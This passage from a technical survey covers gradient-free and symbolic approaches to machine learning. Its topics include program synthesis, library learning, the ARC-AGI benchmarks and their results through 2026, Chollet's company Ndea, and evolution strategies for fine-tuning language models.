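Part of that compute goes to the abstraction phase, which has to consider a huge number of rewritings. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) introduces Stitch, a tool that avoids most of this work. Given three programs that contain the expressions 3 + (2 + 4) × 2, 3 + 4 × (3 + x) and 3 + x × (2 + 1), Stitch starts with an unfinished pattern such as "3 + ?" and fills in the gap step by step until it reaches "3 + a × b", which fits all three.

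Filling a gap in a pattern never increases the number of places where the pattern fits. Stitch can therefore calculate the most that any completion could save, and it drops the pattern if a finished routine already saves more. Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's compression algorithm and used about a hundredth of the memory, with libraries of similar or better quality. It uses no gradients, but it speeds up only the compression of solutions, which another method still has to find.

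Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) point out in *LILO* that DreamCoder spends much of its time rediscovering things that any programmer knows. In LILO, a language model first tries to write programs from verbal descriptions of the tasks, and enumerative search then looks for solutions too. Stitch compresses the resulting programs by extracting new routines, and the language model names and describes each one.

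In a text-editing test, LILO learned a routine for "vowel" and reused it to define "consonant" as anything that isn't a vowel. A search that tried every combination of five letters to find the vowels would have to consider 26⁵, or about 12 million, possibilities. In all three domains tested, LILO solved more tasks than a version of DreamCoder that also used language. The names mattered for performance as well as for human readers. When Stitch's routines had only labels like "fn_42", the language model solved fewer tasks than it did without the routines.

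### World models written as code

A program can also describe how an environment works. WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis presented in 2024, is an agent that learns such a "world model" by acting and observing the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model writes Python functions that predict the next state and the reward for each action. The agent then plans by running these functions, with no further calls to the language model. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), this approach lets WorldCoder learn from little experience and adapt to a new environment by editing its code. That experience doesn't include the enormous amount of text used to train the language model.

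WorldCoder searches for one large program that explains everything, which makes complicated worlds difficult for it. *PoE-World* (2025) reports that programs of this type struggle beyond simple grid worlds, and it uses many small programs instead. Each program gives probabilities for what happens next, and the system multiplies them. Suppose one program gives a 0.8 chance that a game character moves right and a 0.2 chance that it stays put, while another, which deals with walls, gives 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.08 and 0.18, which become 0.31 and 0.69 when rescaled to sum to 1, so the character will probably stay put.

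From a brief demonstration, PoE-World built models of Atari games that were good enough to plan with, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, which requires long exploration across many rooms. This is an advance on grid worlds, but more in modelling than in acting, since the system leaves the hard problem of planning to other methods. Its models can also serve as practice environments for agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. Code models take a lot of computation to produce. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that agents often have to write, refine and query their simulators many times.

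### Ways of combining search with gradients

Neurosymbolic methods combine neural networks with explicit symbols such as program code. Swarat Chaudhuri's 2025 survey, *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, sorts these methods by how they divide the work between the neural and symbolic parts.

| Combination | What the search does | What gradient descent does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and train | Lists possible program structures | Fits the numbers in each one | HOUDINI |
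| Neural-guided search | Builds and tests programs | Trains a network to suggest what to try | DreamCoder |
| Neural relaxation | Completes partial programs | Trains networks that stand in for missing parts | NEAR |
| Distillation | Finds a program that imitates a network | Trains the network to imitate | VIPER |
| Symbolically guided deep learning | Finds programs that label data | Trains a network on the labels | AutoSWAP |
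| Component discovery | Finds or assembles reusable parts | Trains any parts that are neural networks | DreamCoder, HOUDINI |

NEAR, which searches for short programs that classify data, combines program search and gradient descent especially closely. It fills the gaps in an unfinished program with neural networks, trains the result by gradient descent and measures the error. Because a network can imitate almost anything that might fill a gap, this error is roughly the lowest that any finished version could achieve. NEAR uses it to decide which unfinished programs to work on first. Gradient descent therefore guides the search directly, even though the final program may contain no neural network.

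### Do learned programs generalise better, and can people read them?

One program that NEAR produced detects when laboratory mice are sniffing each other. It classifies them as sniffing if they are close together or have similar accelerations. Chaudhuri gives its accuracy as 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a neural network, which is a small loss for a rule that a biologist can check. But the program also contains nine fitted numbers that are harder to interpret, and it is readable largely because people put "distance" and "acceleration" into the language.

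Some of DreamCoder's routines have recognizable functions, such as drawing polygons or spirals, but Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that others are less interpretable. Grand and colleagues say that reading the libraries takes expertise in both the domain and the notation. LILO's automatic names help, but a reader still has to check that each name matches the code.

The argument for better generalisation is that a correct loop works on a list of any length, whereas neural networks often fail at this kind of task after seeing only a modest number of examples. But finding the correct program is difficult, because many programs fit the same few examples. From the prices $5.70, $3.40, $2.80, $5.40 and $3.70, DreamCoder inferred the pattern "dollar sign, digit, point, digit, zero". This fits all five prices but rules out $4.99. A person would know from experience that prices can end in other digits,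 but DreamCoder has no such experience. Still, anyone who reads the pattern can see the mistake and correct it.

### The language still has to come from somewhere

DreamCoder extends its programming language, but people choose the initial operations. For list problems, these included map and tests for square and prime numbers. A task may be unsolvable if an essential operation is missing, but including too many operations makes the search too slow. People also have to select practice tasks that range from easy to hard and whose solutions share useful routines. Ellis and colleagues describe learning a whole language, including its data types and design patterns, as a major open challenge.

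Language models avoid the problem when a task can be solved in an ordinary language such as Python, because they have already learned which programs are plausible. They do worse when a task requires an unusual language. Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith (2026) found in *NARCISSUS* that even strong models use familiar functions that the required language lacks. Their system first gets a few programs from a language model and repairs the parts that break the language's rules. It then enumerates programs, favouring operations that the suggested programs use in the same context without excluding any others. On the ARC visual puzzles, it solved 40% of the tasks, while the language model's own programs solved 13%. Systematic search can therefore add to what a trained network suggests, although here it used a language designed by hand for the puzzles.

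## Program synthesis on the ARC puzzles, and the company Ndea

The ARC puzzles, on which NARCISSUS combined a language model with systematic search, have been the main public contest between program search and deep learning. François Chollet, the creator of the Keras deep-learning software, published the first set in 2019 while working at Google. He expected networks trained by gradient descent to do badly on them and program search to do better. For several years the results matched his prediction. But by November 2026, large commercial AI models were solving nearly all the puzzles, and Chollet was running a company, Ndea, that aims to replace gradient descent.

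### What the puzzles measure

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which one hidden rule turns every input into its output. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), the grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and the solver gets two attempts per puzzle, with no credit for a nearly correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, red lines act as mirrors and the solver has to draw the reflections of light-blue diamonds. In another, the solver has to extract a coloured checkerboard from a grey background.

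No two puzzles share a rule, so a programmer can't write the rules in advance. The rules use only what psychologists call core knowledge, of things like objects, counting and simple geometry, which nearly everyone has without special schooling. Even so, Vahdati and colleagues cite average scores of 77% for online workers on one public set of the original puzzles and 60% for individual test-takers on the harder second version.

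Chollet designed the puzzles around a definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its experience and built-in knowledge. By this definition, if two programs have the same built-in knowledge and play chess equally well, the one that needed ten practice games is more intelligent than the one that needed millions. A high score is therefore weak evidence of intelligence unless we also know the system's experience, its built-in knowledge and how much computation it used, since even blind trial and error would solve the puzzles with unlimited computation.

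Chollet's case for programs starts from the small number of examples, since three pairs of grids are far too few to train an ordinary network from scratch. ARC Prize, which he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded to run a contest on the puzzles, argued in 2024 that deep learning in effect memorises answers and situations from its many training examples, which doesn't help with an unfamiliar rule. A program can express a rule exactly, and a computer can check it against the examples before using it. But there are a great many programs to search, so Chollet wanted neural networks to guide the search, much as DreamCoder's network does.

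### A small puzzle, solved by search

The following puzzle is simpler than a real ARC puzzle. Each digit stands for a colour, with 0 for black, and a slash separates the top row from the bottom row.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 / 1 0 | 1 0 0 1 / 1 0 0 1 |
| Example 2 | 2 0 / 3 0 | 2 0 0 2 / 3 0 0 3 |
| Test | 4 0 / 0 5 | ? |

Suppose the programming language has four ways to transform a grid: leave it unchanged, flip it left to right, flip it top to bottom, or rotate it 180 degrees. It also has two ways to join two grids, side by side or one above the other. There are then 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 possible programs that transform two copies of the input and join the results.

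Four of the 32 reproduce the first example, because its input looks the same upside down. Only one of those four also reproduces the second example:

beside(grid, mirror(grid))

On the test input, it gives 4 0 0 4 on the top row and 0 5 5 0 on the bottom. The computer needed no training, and anyone can read the rule. But a language that covers the real puzzles needs many more operations, and there are soon too many programs to try.

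### Programs written by people, then by language models

ARC scores are comparable only if they come from the same puzzles. The public sets are online with their answers, so developers can study them and language models may have trained on them. ARC Prize tests commercial models on semi-private sets, so those puzzles pass through the companies' computers. It keeps the private sets for a contest on the website Kaggle, where entries run offline with limited computing power.

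Johan Sokrates Wind won the first Kaggle contest, in 2020, without a neural network. His program combined grid operations he had written by hand into short sequences and kept the results that matched the examples. It solved about 20% of the private puzzles, a strong result at a time when the language model GPT-3 scored zero.

Language models removed the need to write a special library. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle and kept the ones that reproduced the examples. He scored 43% on the semi-private set of the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Berman, in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, replaced this one-off sampling with a form of evolution. A language model wrote a batch of programs, the computer scored them on the examples, and the model revised the best ones over several generations. This raised the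 semi-private score to 53.6% in December 2024.

A system called SOAR also trained the language model on its own attempts. Suppose the model writes a program for the mirror puzzle that flips the second copy upside down. The program is wrong for that puzzle, but it correctly solves a different puzzle whose outputs are the ones the program produced. SOAR relabels failures this way and uses them to fine-tune the model by gradient descent. It reached 52% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles using open models, and the paper describing it won an ARC Prize award in 2025.

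These methods struggled with ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in March 2025. Its rules combine more steps and depend more on context, and its designers removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve. *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge* (Barbadillo, 2025) trained a model on relabelled attempts, much as SOAR did. The model did better than search alone for the same number of attempts but solved none of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

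Better language models helped more. In September 2025 Eric Pang's system scored about 26% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set, at roughly $4 a puzzle. It kept successful programs in a library and gave them to the language model as starting points for later puzzles. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, reported 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, and 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 a puzzle.

Berman's second system evolved instructions in plain English instead of Python, and a language model carried them out. This fits poorly with the original argument for programs, which relied on exact rules that a computer can run. English instructions are flexible, but a trained network has to interpret them and can do so differently each time.

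### Networks trained on the puzzles

In the Kaggle contests, teams that trained networks overtook the teams that searched for programs. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the second version of the puzzles, the team MindsAI had the best score on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024, at 55.5%. MindsAI didn't release its code, so the prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%.

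Both relied on test-time training, which means continuing gradient descent on the puzzle being solved. A team might rotate the three examples and swap their colours to make many variants, train the network to predict one example's output from the others, and then have it predict the test output. This responds to Chollet's complaint about fixed networks that repeat what they have memorised, because the weights change for every puzzle, but it still uses gradient descent to change them.

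The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), lists 1,455 teams and a top private score of 24%, at $0.20 a puzzle. The winner, NVARC, a team from the chip company Nvidia, trained a fairly small language model on synthetic puzzles, using hundreds of thousands of them according to Vahdati and colleagues. The ARChitects came second with 16.5% and MindsAI third with 12.6%.

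The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only seven million parameters, improves its answer by passing it repeatedly through the same network. It scored 45% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and is not trained before it is given a puzzle. It starts from random weights and uses gradient descent to search for the shortest description of that puzzle's grids, including the missing output. It solved 20% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 34% of the easier training puzzles, but only about 4% of ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's 2025 results.

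CompressARC is important because it minimises description length, as the Bayesian methods do, but searches with gradients. Gradient descent evidently doesn't always need a large dataset. However, CompressARC's designers built a lot of knowledge into the network's structure, much as Wind supplied his operations. For example, they built in the fact that rotating a grid or swapping two colours usually leaves the rule unchanged.

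### Large commercial models

In December 2024 OpenAI tested a preview of o3, a language model trained to reason at length before it answers. It scored 75.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 set, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Berman puts the cost of the lower score at $200 a puzzle. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet called the result a surprising and important jump, and pointed out that the GPT models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. He also said that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles.

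ARC-AGI-2 stayed difficult for about a year longer. The scores below come from Vahdati and colleagues through Gemini 3 Deep Think. Later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't give costs. ARC Prize normally tests commercial models on the semi-private set, but its list doesn't show which set was used for each score.

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
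| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | 54% | $30 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | early 2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 92.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | – |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 95.8% | – |

Of these systems, Poetiq's most resembles program synthesis. It had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write solutions, check them and revise them repeatedly. IntuitionLabs gives even higher scores for two later systems of this kind, 95.1% for Imbue's Darwinian Evolver and 97.9% for Confluence Lab, but doesn't say which puzzles they were tested on. For a while, adding a search procedure around a language model raised its score a great deal, but by late 2026 models without one were scoring close to the maximum on ARC Prize's list.

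This also outdates one conclusion of the survey by Vahdati and colleagues, which covers work up to February 2026. They found that every approach, including program synthesis, scored a half to two-thirds lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on combining rules. GPT-6 Astra scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.0% on the second, so any such limit applied to the systems of the time.

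### ARC-AGI-3, and the importance of memory

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the fixed puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, discover the goal, predict what each action will do and plan a route. Scores depend partly on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so trying everything lowers the score. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, by the blogger ddxgz, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games that spring and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, while people could solve them all.

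The gap closed within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model two scores on the semi-private games, both from September 2026. The difference lies in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and stores information between calls:

- With ARC Prize's Standard harness, which keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write, Astra scored 62.7% and the test cost $26,098.
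- With the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between calls and compresses long histories, it scored 99.9% and the test cost $18,817.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" the benchmark, and quotes only the higher figure. The Standard score is better for comparing different companies' models. But with the same weights, Astra gained 37 points when it could keep its earlier reasoning, so a lack of memory explains much of its lower score under the Standard harness. ARC Prize lists scores of 100.00% for GPT-6.2 in November and 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It doesn't name the harness for either, and its figure for GPT-6 is the Provider Adapter one, so these scores shouldn't be compared with the Standard score of 62.7%.

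Two of ARC Prize's observations bear on Chollet's argument. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Astra, a model trained by gradient descent, thus did better than most people on the part of his definition that the games can measure, which is how quickly a player learns a new game once it starts. ARC Prize also found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models. It wrote down the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand, in effect a domain-specific language, to track the state of the game and plan.

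Chollet seems to have been right that compact symbolic rules are a good way to handle an unfamiliar problem. Surprisingly, a large trained network can learn to produce and use these rules without a separate program-search engine.

Smaller systems are further from solving the puzzles, and writing code still helps them. Tufa Labs won the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize, for entries up to 30 June, with "The Duck", which ARC Prize (2026) describes as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python. The 2026 contest on the older puzzles has a target of 85% on the private set within Kaggle's computing limits, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. Entries closed on 2 November, and ARC Prize scheduled the results for 4 December 2026.

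### AlexNot, a test without neural networks

Almost every system since 2020 has contained a trained network, so the scores say little about how far program search can get alone. Nicky Case and Nora Danger built AlexNot to find out. Its name is a joke about AlexNet. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a system with three main parts:

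- A score favours programs that compress the examples, counting both a program's errors and its complexity. This is close to the description length used in Bayesian program learning.
- An evolutionary search varies candidate programs and keeps the better ones.
- Hand-built pattern-matchers, based on core knowledge, tell the search where to look. In the mirror puzzle, for example, noticing that the output is twice as wide as the input but no taller would rule out half the programs at once.

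AlexNot keeps many candidates and treats them as an approximate posterior distribution, so it can keep several possible rules when the examples fit more than one. People can read every step of its reasoning.

It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, which amounts to 16 of the 120 puzzles. Case and Danger describe the score as on a par with the top three private scores of 2025. That comparison is too generous, because the third-placed team scored 12.6% on puzzles that nobody outside ARC Prize had seen, whereas anyone designing pattern-matchers can see the public puzzles. Only a private score would show how well AlexNot's hand-built knowledge carries over to new rules.

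The cost is more impressive. AlexNot takes about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which Case and Danger price at $0.000035, and NVARC costs over 5,000 times as much. Their figure implies a processor that costs less than half a cent an hour, which is very cheap. Even if the processor cost ten times that, NVARC would still be over 500 times as expensive, and AlexNot needs no expensive training run beforehand.

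Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC's 2025 system and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. They conclude that neural and symbolic methods work better together than either does alone. This is plausible, because a search over explicit programs is likely to solve some puzzles that a network misses. The difference between 31.53% and NVARC's 24% doesn't measure AlexNot's contribution, because the 24% comes from the private puzzles and the leaderboard shown during a contest uses a different set.

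In a separate experiment, a version called AlexNot-ODE recovered known differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy measurements. For ARC-AGI-3, Case and Danger offer only design sketches. They call the project a proof of concept and don't want AI to return to purely symbolic methods. They also acknowledge that Anthropic's Claude models helped with the code and research, so trained neural networks had some part in making AlexNot, although it runs without one.

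Compared with Wind's 2020 search, AlexNot shows that symbolic methods can still make some progress on puzzles chosen to resist brute force. But it fails on more than 80% of the public puzzles, while the best commercial models fail on about 5% of the puzzles in ARC Prize's tests. AlexNot's time limit of 30 seconds is very short, so the obvious next question is whether more computation would close much of this gap.

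### Ndea and symbolic descent

Chollet left Google after ten years and started Ndea with Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. *Ndea*, a listing by the start-up investor Y Combinator, gives a founding year of 2024 and a team size of 15. The name combines the Greek words *ennoia* (intuitive understanding) and *dianoia* (logical reasoning). The company's first goal was to merge deep learning with program synthesis, and its long-term aim is AI that can make scientific discoveries by itself.

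When Ndea launched publicly in early 2025, it planned a hybrid approach in which deep learning would guide a search for programs, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. Gradient descent would still be important under this plan, because it would train the network that suggests where to search.

By spring 2026 Ndea was stating a more radical aim. On 3 April it posted a quotation that describes its work, under the name "Symbolic Descent", as "a new branch of machine learning" and an alternative to deep learning. Chollet had already explained the idea in an interview with Y Combinator. According to Summify's machine-written summary of the interview, Ndea wants to replace the neural network with the shortest symbolic model that explains the data, using symbolic descent to find it. Chollet expects such models to need much less training data.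 The Y Combinator Startup Podcast lists a chapter of the interview on whether AGI (artificial general intelligence) could fit in 10,000 lines of code.

The preference for short models also appears in Bayesian program learning and DreamCoder. An efficient way to find them would be new, but the public descriptions don't explain how symbolic descent would do it. "Descent" suggests a series of small edits that each improve the program, but it's hard to know which edit to make. Suppose a program has 20 steps and each could be any of 100 operations. There are about 2,000 ways to change one step and about two million ways to change two. If no single change helps, the search may have to try a large share of the pairs. Training a neural network avoids this search because the gradient shows how to adjust every weight at once.

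The mirror puzzle has the same problem on a small scale. In the second example, a program that places an unmirrored copy on the right is one edit away from the solution, but it gets all four cells of that copy wrong. A program that flips the copy upside down also gets all four wrong, so the error doesn't show that the first program is close or that flipping the copy upside down doesn't help. Symbolic descent would need either a better measure of progress than the number of wrong cells or a network that has learned which edits tend to work. Using a network would again make it a hybrid.

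Ndea has given outsiders little information to judge its progress by. Y Combinator's listing mentions no published result, and the statements about symbolic descent include no algorithm or score.

### Chollet's reply to the scores

Chollet's public position on language models has softened. In 2024, he told the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that they were a dead end for AGI and that OpenAI had set the field back by five to ten years, as Afifi-Sabet recounts in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. After o3's result that December, he wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". In the 2026 interview, according to Summify's summary, he accepted that scaling up deep learning was driving progress but argued that it wasn't necessarily the best route.

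Chollet had also expected the ARC-AGI-3 scores to rise. In a post from February 2026, before the games' full release, he predicted that models would saturate them in about a year, as quoted by a commenter on Hacker News. He added that "numbers will go up fast" if the big laboratories targeted the games directly, as he said they had done with ARC-AGI-2. Under the more generous harness, models saturated the games in about seven months.

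Targeting matters under his definition of intelligence. A company that trains a model on thousands of similar games raises the model's skill by giving it more experience, so a high score reveals less about how efficiently the model learns. The companies' training data are mostly secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from this kind of practice. But this explanation is weakened by the fact that it could account for almost any success by a large model. It must also account for Astra learning most of the test games, which were new to it, in fewer actions than a typical person.

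A fair test of Chollet's claim would hold the training data and built-in knowledge fixed and compare what each method learns from them. CompressARC, which uses gradient descent, and AlexNot come closest, since neither trains on other puzzles. AlexNot scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2 and CompressARC scored about 4%, but each has its own hand-built assumptions, so we can't attribute the gap to the search method alone. To show that symbolic descent is a better way to learn, Ndea would have to match strong networks with much less data, on problems its designers hadn't prepared the system for.

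## Evolving the weights of neural networks

Evolution can search for neural network weights as well as for programs like AlexNot's. This approach, called neuroevolution, keeps the network and changes only how it learns. It needs only a score for each candidate, so it can train networks whose error has no usable gradient. Its two main families are genetic algorithms and evolution strategies. A genetic algorithm makes progress only when it finds a better network, whereas a modern evolution strategy estimates a gradient.

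### Genetic algorithms and NEAT

A genetic algorithm starts with a population of random networks and repeats three operations:

1. Selection scores every network and keeps the best as parents.
2. Recombination, or crossover, makes a child by taking some weights from one parent and some from another.
3. Mutation makes small random changes to the child.

Crossover often damages neural networks because two networks can do the same job with their hidden units in a different order. Suppose one parent detects edges with its first unit and corners with its second, and the other parent does the reverse. A child with the first unit of one parent and the second unit of the other may have two edge detectors and no corner detector.

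Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen addressed this in 2002 with NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which numbers every new connection when it first appears so that crossover can match connections with the same number. NEAT also evolves the network's structure, starting with inputs wired directly to outputs and adding units and connections through mutation. A new unit usually lowers the score at first, so NEAT groups similar networks into species that compete mainly among themselves, which gives the new structure time to improve. One standard test is to balance two poles on a moving cart without information about their speeds. On this test, NEAT needed about a fifth as many trials as the best earlier method, though the networks were tiny by today's standards.

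### Evolution strategies

The original evolution strategies of the 1960s compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two. The modern kind doesn't pick a winner. It makes N copies of the network, adds random noise to every weight in each copy, scores the copies, and moves the original network towards the noise that scored well:

new weights = old weights + α × (1/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

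Here ε₁ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, drawn from a bell curve, and the first copy's weights are "old weights + σε₁". The number σ sets the size of the noise, and α sets the size of the step. Z₁ is the first copy's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average score of all the copies.

The two-weight model in the first section, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, shows why this works. Backpropagation gave slopes of 12 and 4, and evolution strategies can estimate the same slopes from losses alone. To keep the arithmetic short, each change to a weight here is either +0.1 or −0.1.

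| Change to w₁ | Change to w₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 3.976 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 2.832 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | 1.248 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.744 |

The estimate for w₁ is the total loss of the copies in which it rose, minus the total loss of those in which it fell, divided by 4 × 0.1. This gives 4.816 / 0.4 = 12.04. The same calculation for w₂ gives 4.12. Four random changes would be less evenly balanced than these, so a real estimate from four copies would be much rougher.

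With bell-curve noise, the method estimates the gradient of a smoothed objective. If F(θ) is the score of a network with weights θ, the smoothed score is the average score of its noisy copies:

F_σ(θ) = average of F(θ + σε)

gradient of F_σ(θ) = (1/σ) × average of F(θ + σε) × ε

The second line follows from the shape of the bell curve. Moving the curve's centre slightly in one direction makes points on that side more probable and points on the other side less probable, in proportion to their distance from the centre. The change in the average score therefore depends only on the scores and the noise.

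Smoothing creates slopes where the original score is flat. Suppose a network scores 1 if a particular weight is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Backpropagation gives a slope of zero on either side of the threshold. But if the weight is one σ below the threshold, about 16% of the noisy copies land above it, and moving the weight closer raises that percentage and therefore the average score.

Evolution strategies are gradient-free in the sense used here because they never differentiate through the model, but they still follow a gradient. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that their average update approaches the ordinary gradient as the network grows, provided σ shrinks faster than one over the square root of the number of weights.

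### The Atari results of 2017

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026), Qiu, Gan and colleagues credit Tim Salimans and his colleagues at OpenAI with first applying evolution strategies to deep networks. The OpenAI team trained a network on each of 51 Atari games, taking about an hour per game with 720 processors. Evolution strategies scored higher than A3C, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, on 23 games and lower on 28. They used a billion frames per game, compared with 320 million for A3C, but required about the same amount of neural network computation because they need no backward pass.

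The method was fast because its work splits easily across processors. Each processor can recreate the others' noise from a shared random seed, so they exchange scores instead of millions of weights or gradients.

Later that year, Felipe Such and his colleagues at Uber tried a simple genetic algorithm. It kept the best 20 of 1,000 networks in each generation and used mutation without crossover. It worked on networks with up to about four million weights. Of 13 Atari games, it beat each of A3C, OpenAI's evolution strategy and the gradient-based method DQN on six. Training took about four hours on one desktop computer, or one hour on 720 processors. But random networks also outscored the gradient-trained ones on a few games, so some of the success reflects how easy those games were.

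These results showed that evolution could compete with gradient-based reinforcement learning on small networks. They didn't show that it could train large ones.

### Why a billion weights should be too many

In a large network, as the first section explained, a single random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, and averaging many of them helps only slowly. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, split the update into a signal along the true gradient and noise at right angles to it. If the score changes linearly with the weights, the signal has size α, and the noise has a typical size of

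α × √((n − 1) / N)

where n is the number of weights. Adding copies shrinks the noise but leaves the signal unchanged. The cosine of the angle between the update and the gradient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle, is therefore about

1 / √(1 + (n − 1) / N)

When n is much larger than N, this is close to √(N/n). For 30 copies of a network with a billion weights, it is about 0.0002. An update within 45 degrees of the gradient would need about a billion copies, which is no better than changing the weights one at a time.

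The formula agrees with experiment. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) used 8,192 random directions to estimate gradients for blocks of 256 weights in a language model. The formula predicts a cosine of about 0.98, and they measured between 0.980 and 0.984. An accurate estimate is easy to get with 32 directions per weight, as in this experiment, but looks hopeless with 30 directions for a billion weights.

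### Why fine-tuning works anyway

Qiu and colleagues nevertheless fine-tuned language models with up to 14 billion weights, and report that 30 copies per step were enough for models with billions of weights. They say that earlier work used 10,000 copies or more for networks with at most a few million weights, but Sarkar and colleagues report that the most OpenAI used was 1,440.

The likely explanation is that changing a pretrained network's weights in most directions hardly affects the task. Suppose only 100 of the billion directions matter. The noise in those 100 is then about 1.8 times as large as the signal, while the noise in all billion is nearly 6,000 times as large. Over many steps, the signal accumulates because it keeps pointing the same way, while the noise in the 100 directions partly cancels. The noise in the other directions moves the weights a long way but hardly affects the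 task.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tested this by treating the useless movement as a random walk. After T steps, the walk should have covered a distance of about

α × √(nT / N)

Hoy and colleagues' model had about four billion weights, with α = 0.00075 and N = 30. The formula gives 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0, so almost all the movement in the weights was random drift. They also blended the final weights with those of a model trained by gradients, and accuracy didn't collapse at any mixing ratio, as we would expect if the drift is mostly harmless to the trained tasks.

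Dailey and colleagues found that for long stretches of training, all 30 noisy copies scored worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. This is an even odder sign that the method isn't ordinary selection. In a space with so many dimensions, all the copies lie at nearly the same distance from the original, so the noise lowers their scores by about the same amount. The differences between their scores still indicate which directions are better.

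With Dailey and colleagues' settings, the update was also about 11 times shorter than the disturbance, so if damage grows with the square of the distance, the update does only about 1/120 as much damage. A genetic algorithm that kept its best network would have stopped improving at this point, because no copy was better than the parent. When Dailey's team took a short step towards the best of the 30 copies, the model improved, but less than when they averaged all 30.

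### Results against reinforcement learning

Evolution strategies are usually compared with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement learning method for language models. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and backpropagation makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable. GRPO varies the words the model chooses, whereas evolution strategies vary its weights.

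Qiu and colleagues tested evolution strategies and reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. Evolution strategies beat every version of reinforcement learning on all seven models tested. They raised the accuracy of a model with three billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 43.8%. On standard mathematics tests, the two approaches did about equally well.

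Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolution strategy but got a different result, with GRPO ahead in seven of their eight comparisons, usually by less than five percentage points. The two teams' Countdown scores overlap for two models.

| Model | Study | Evolution strategies | Best reinforcement learning result |
|---|---|---|---|
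| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

For Llama, the two teams report similar scores for evolution, but reinforcement learning did more than twice as well for Abdi's team as for Qiu's. This suggests that Qiu's team may have beaten a weak baseline, although they searched for good settings for each reinforcement learning run and used one fixed group of settings for their own method. Differences in how the teams measured accuracy could also explain some of the gap.

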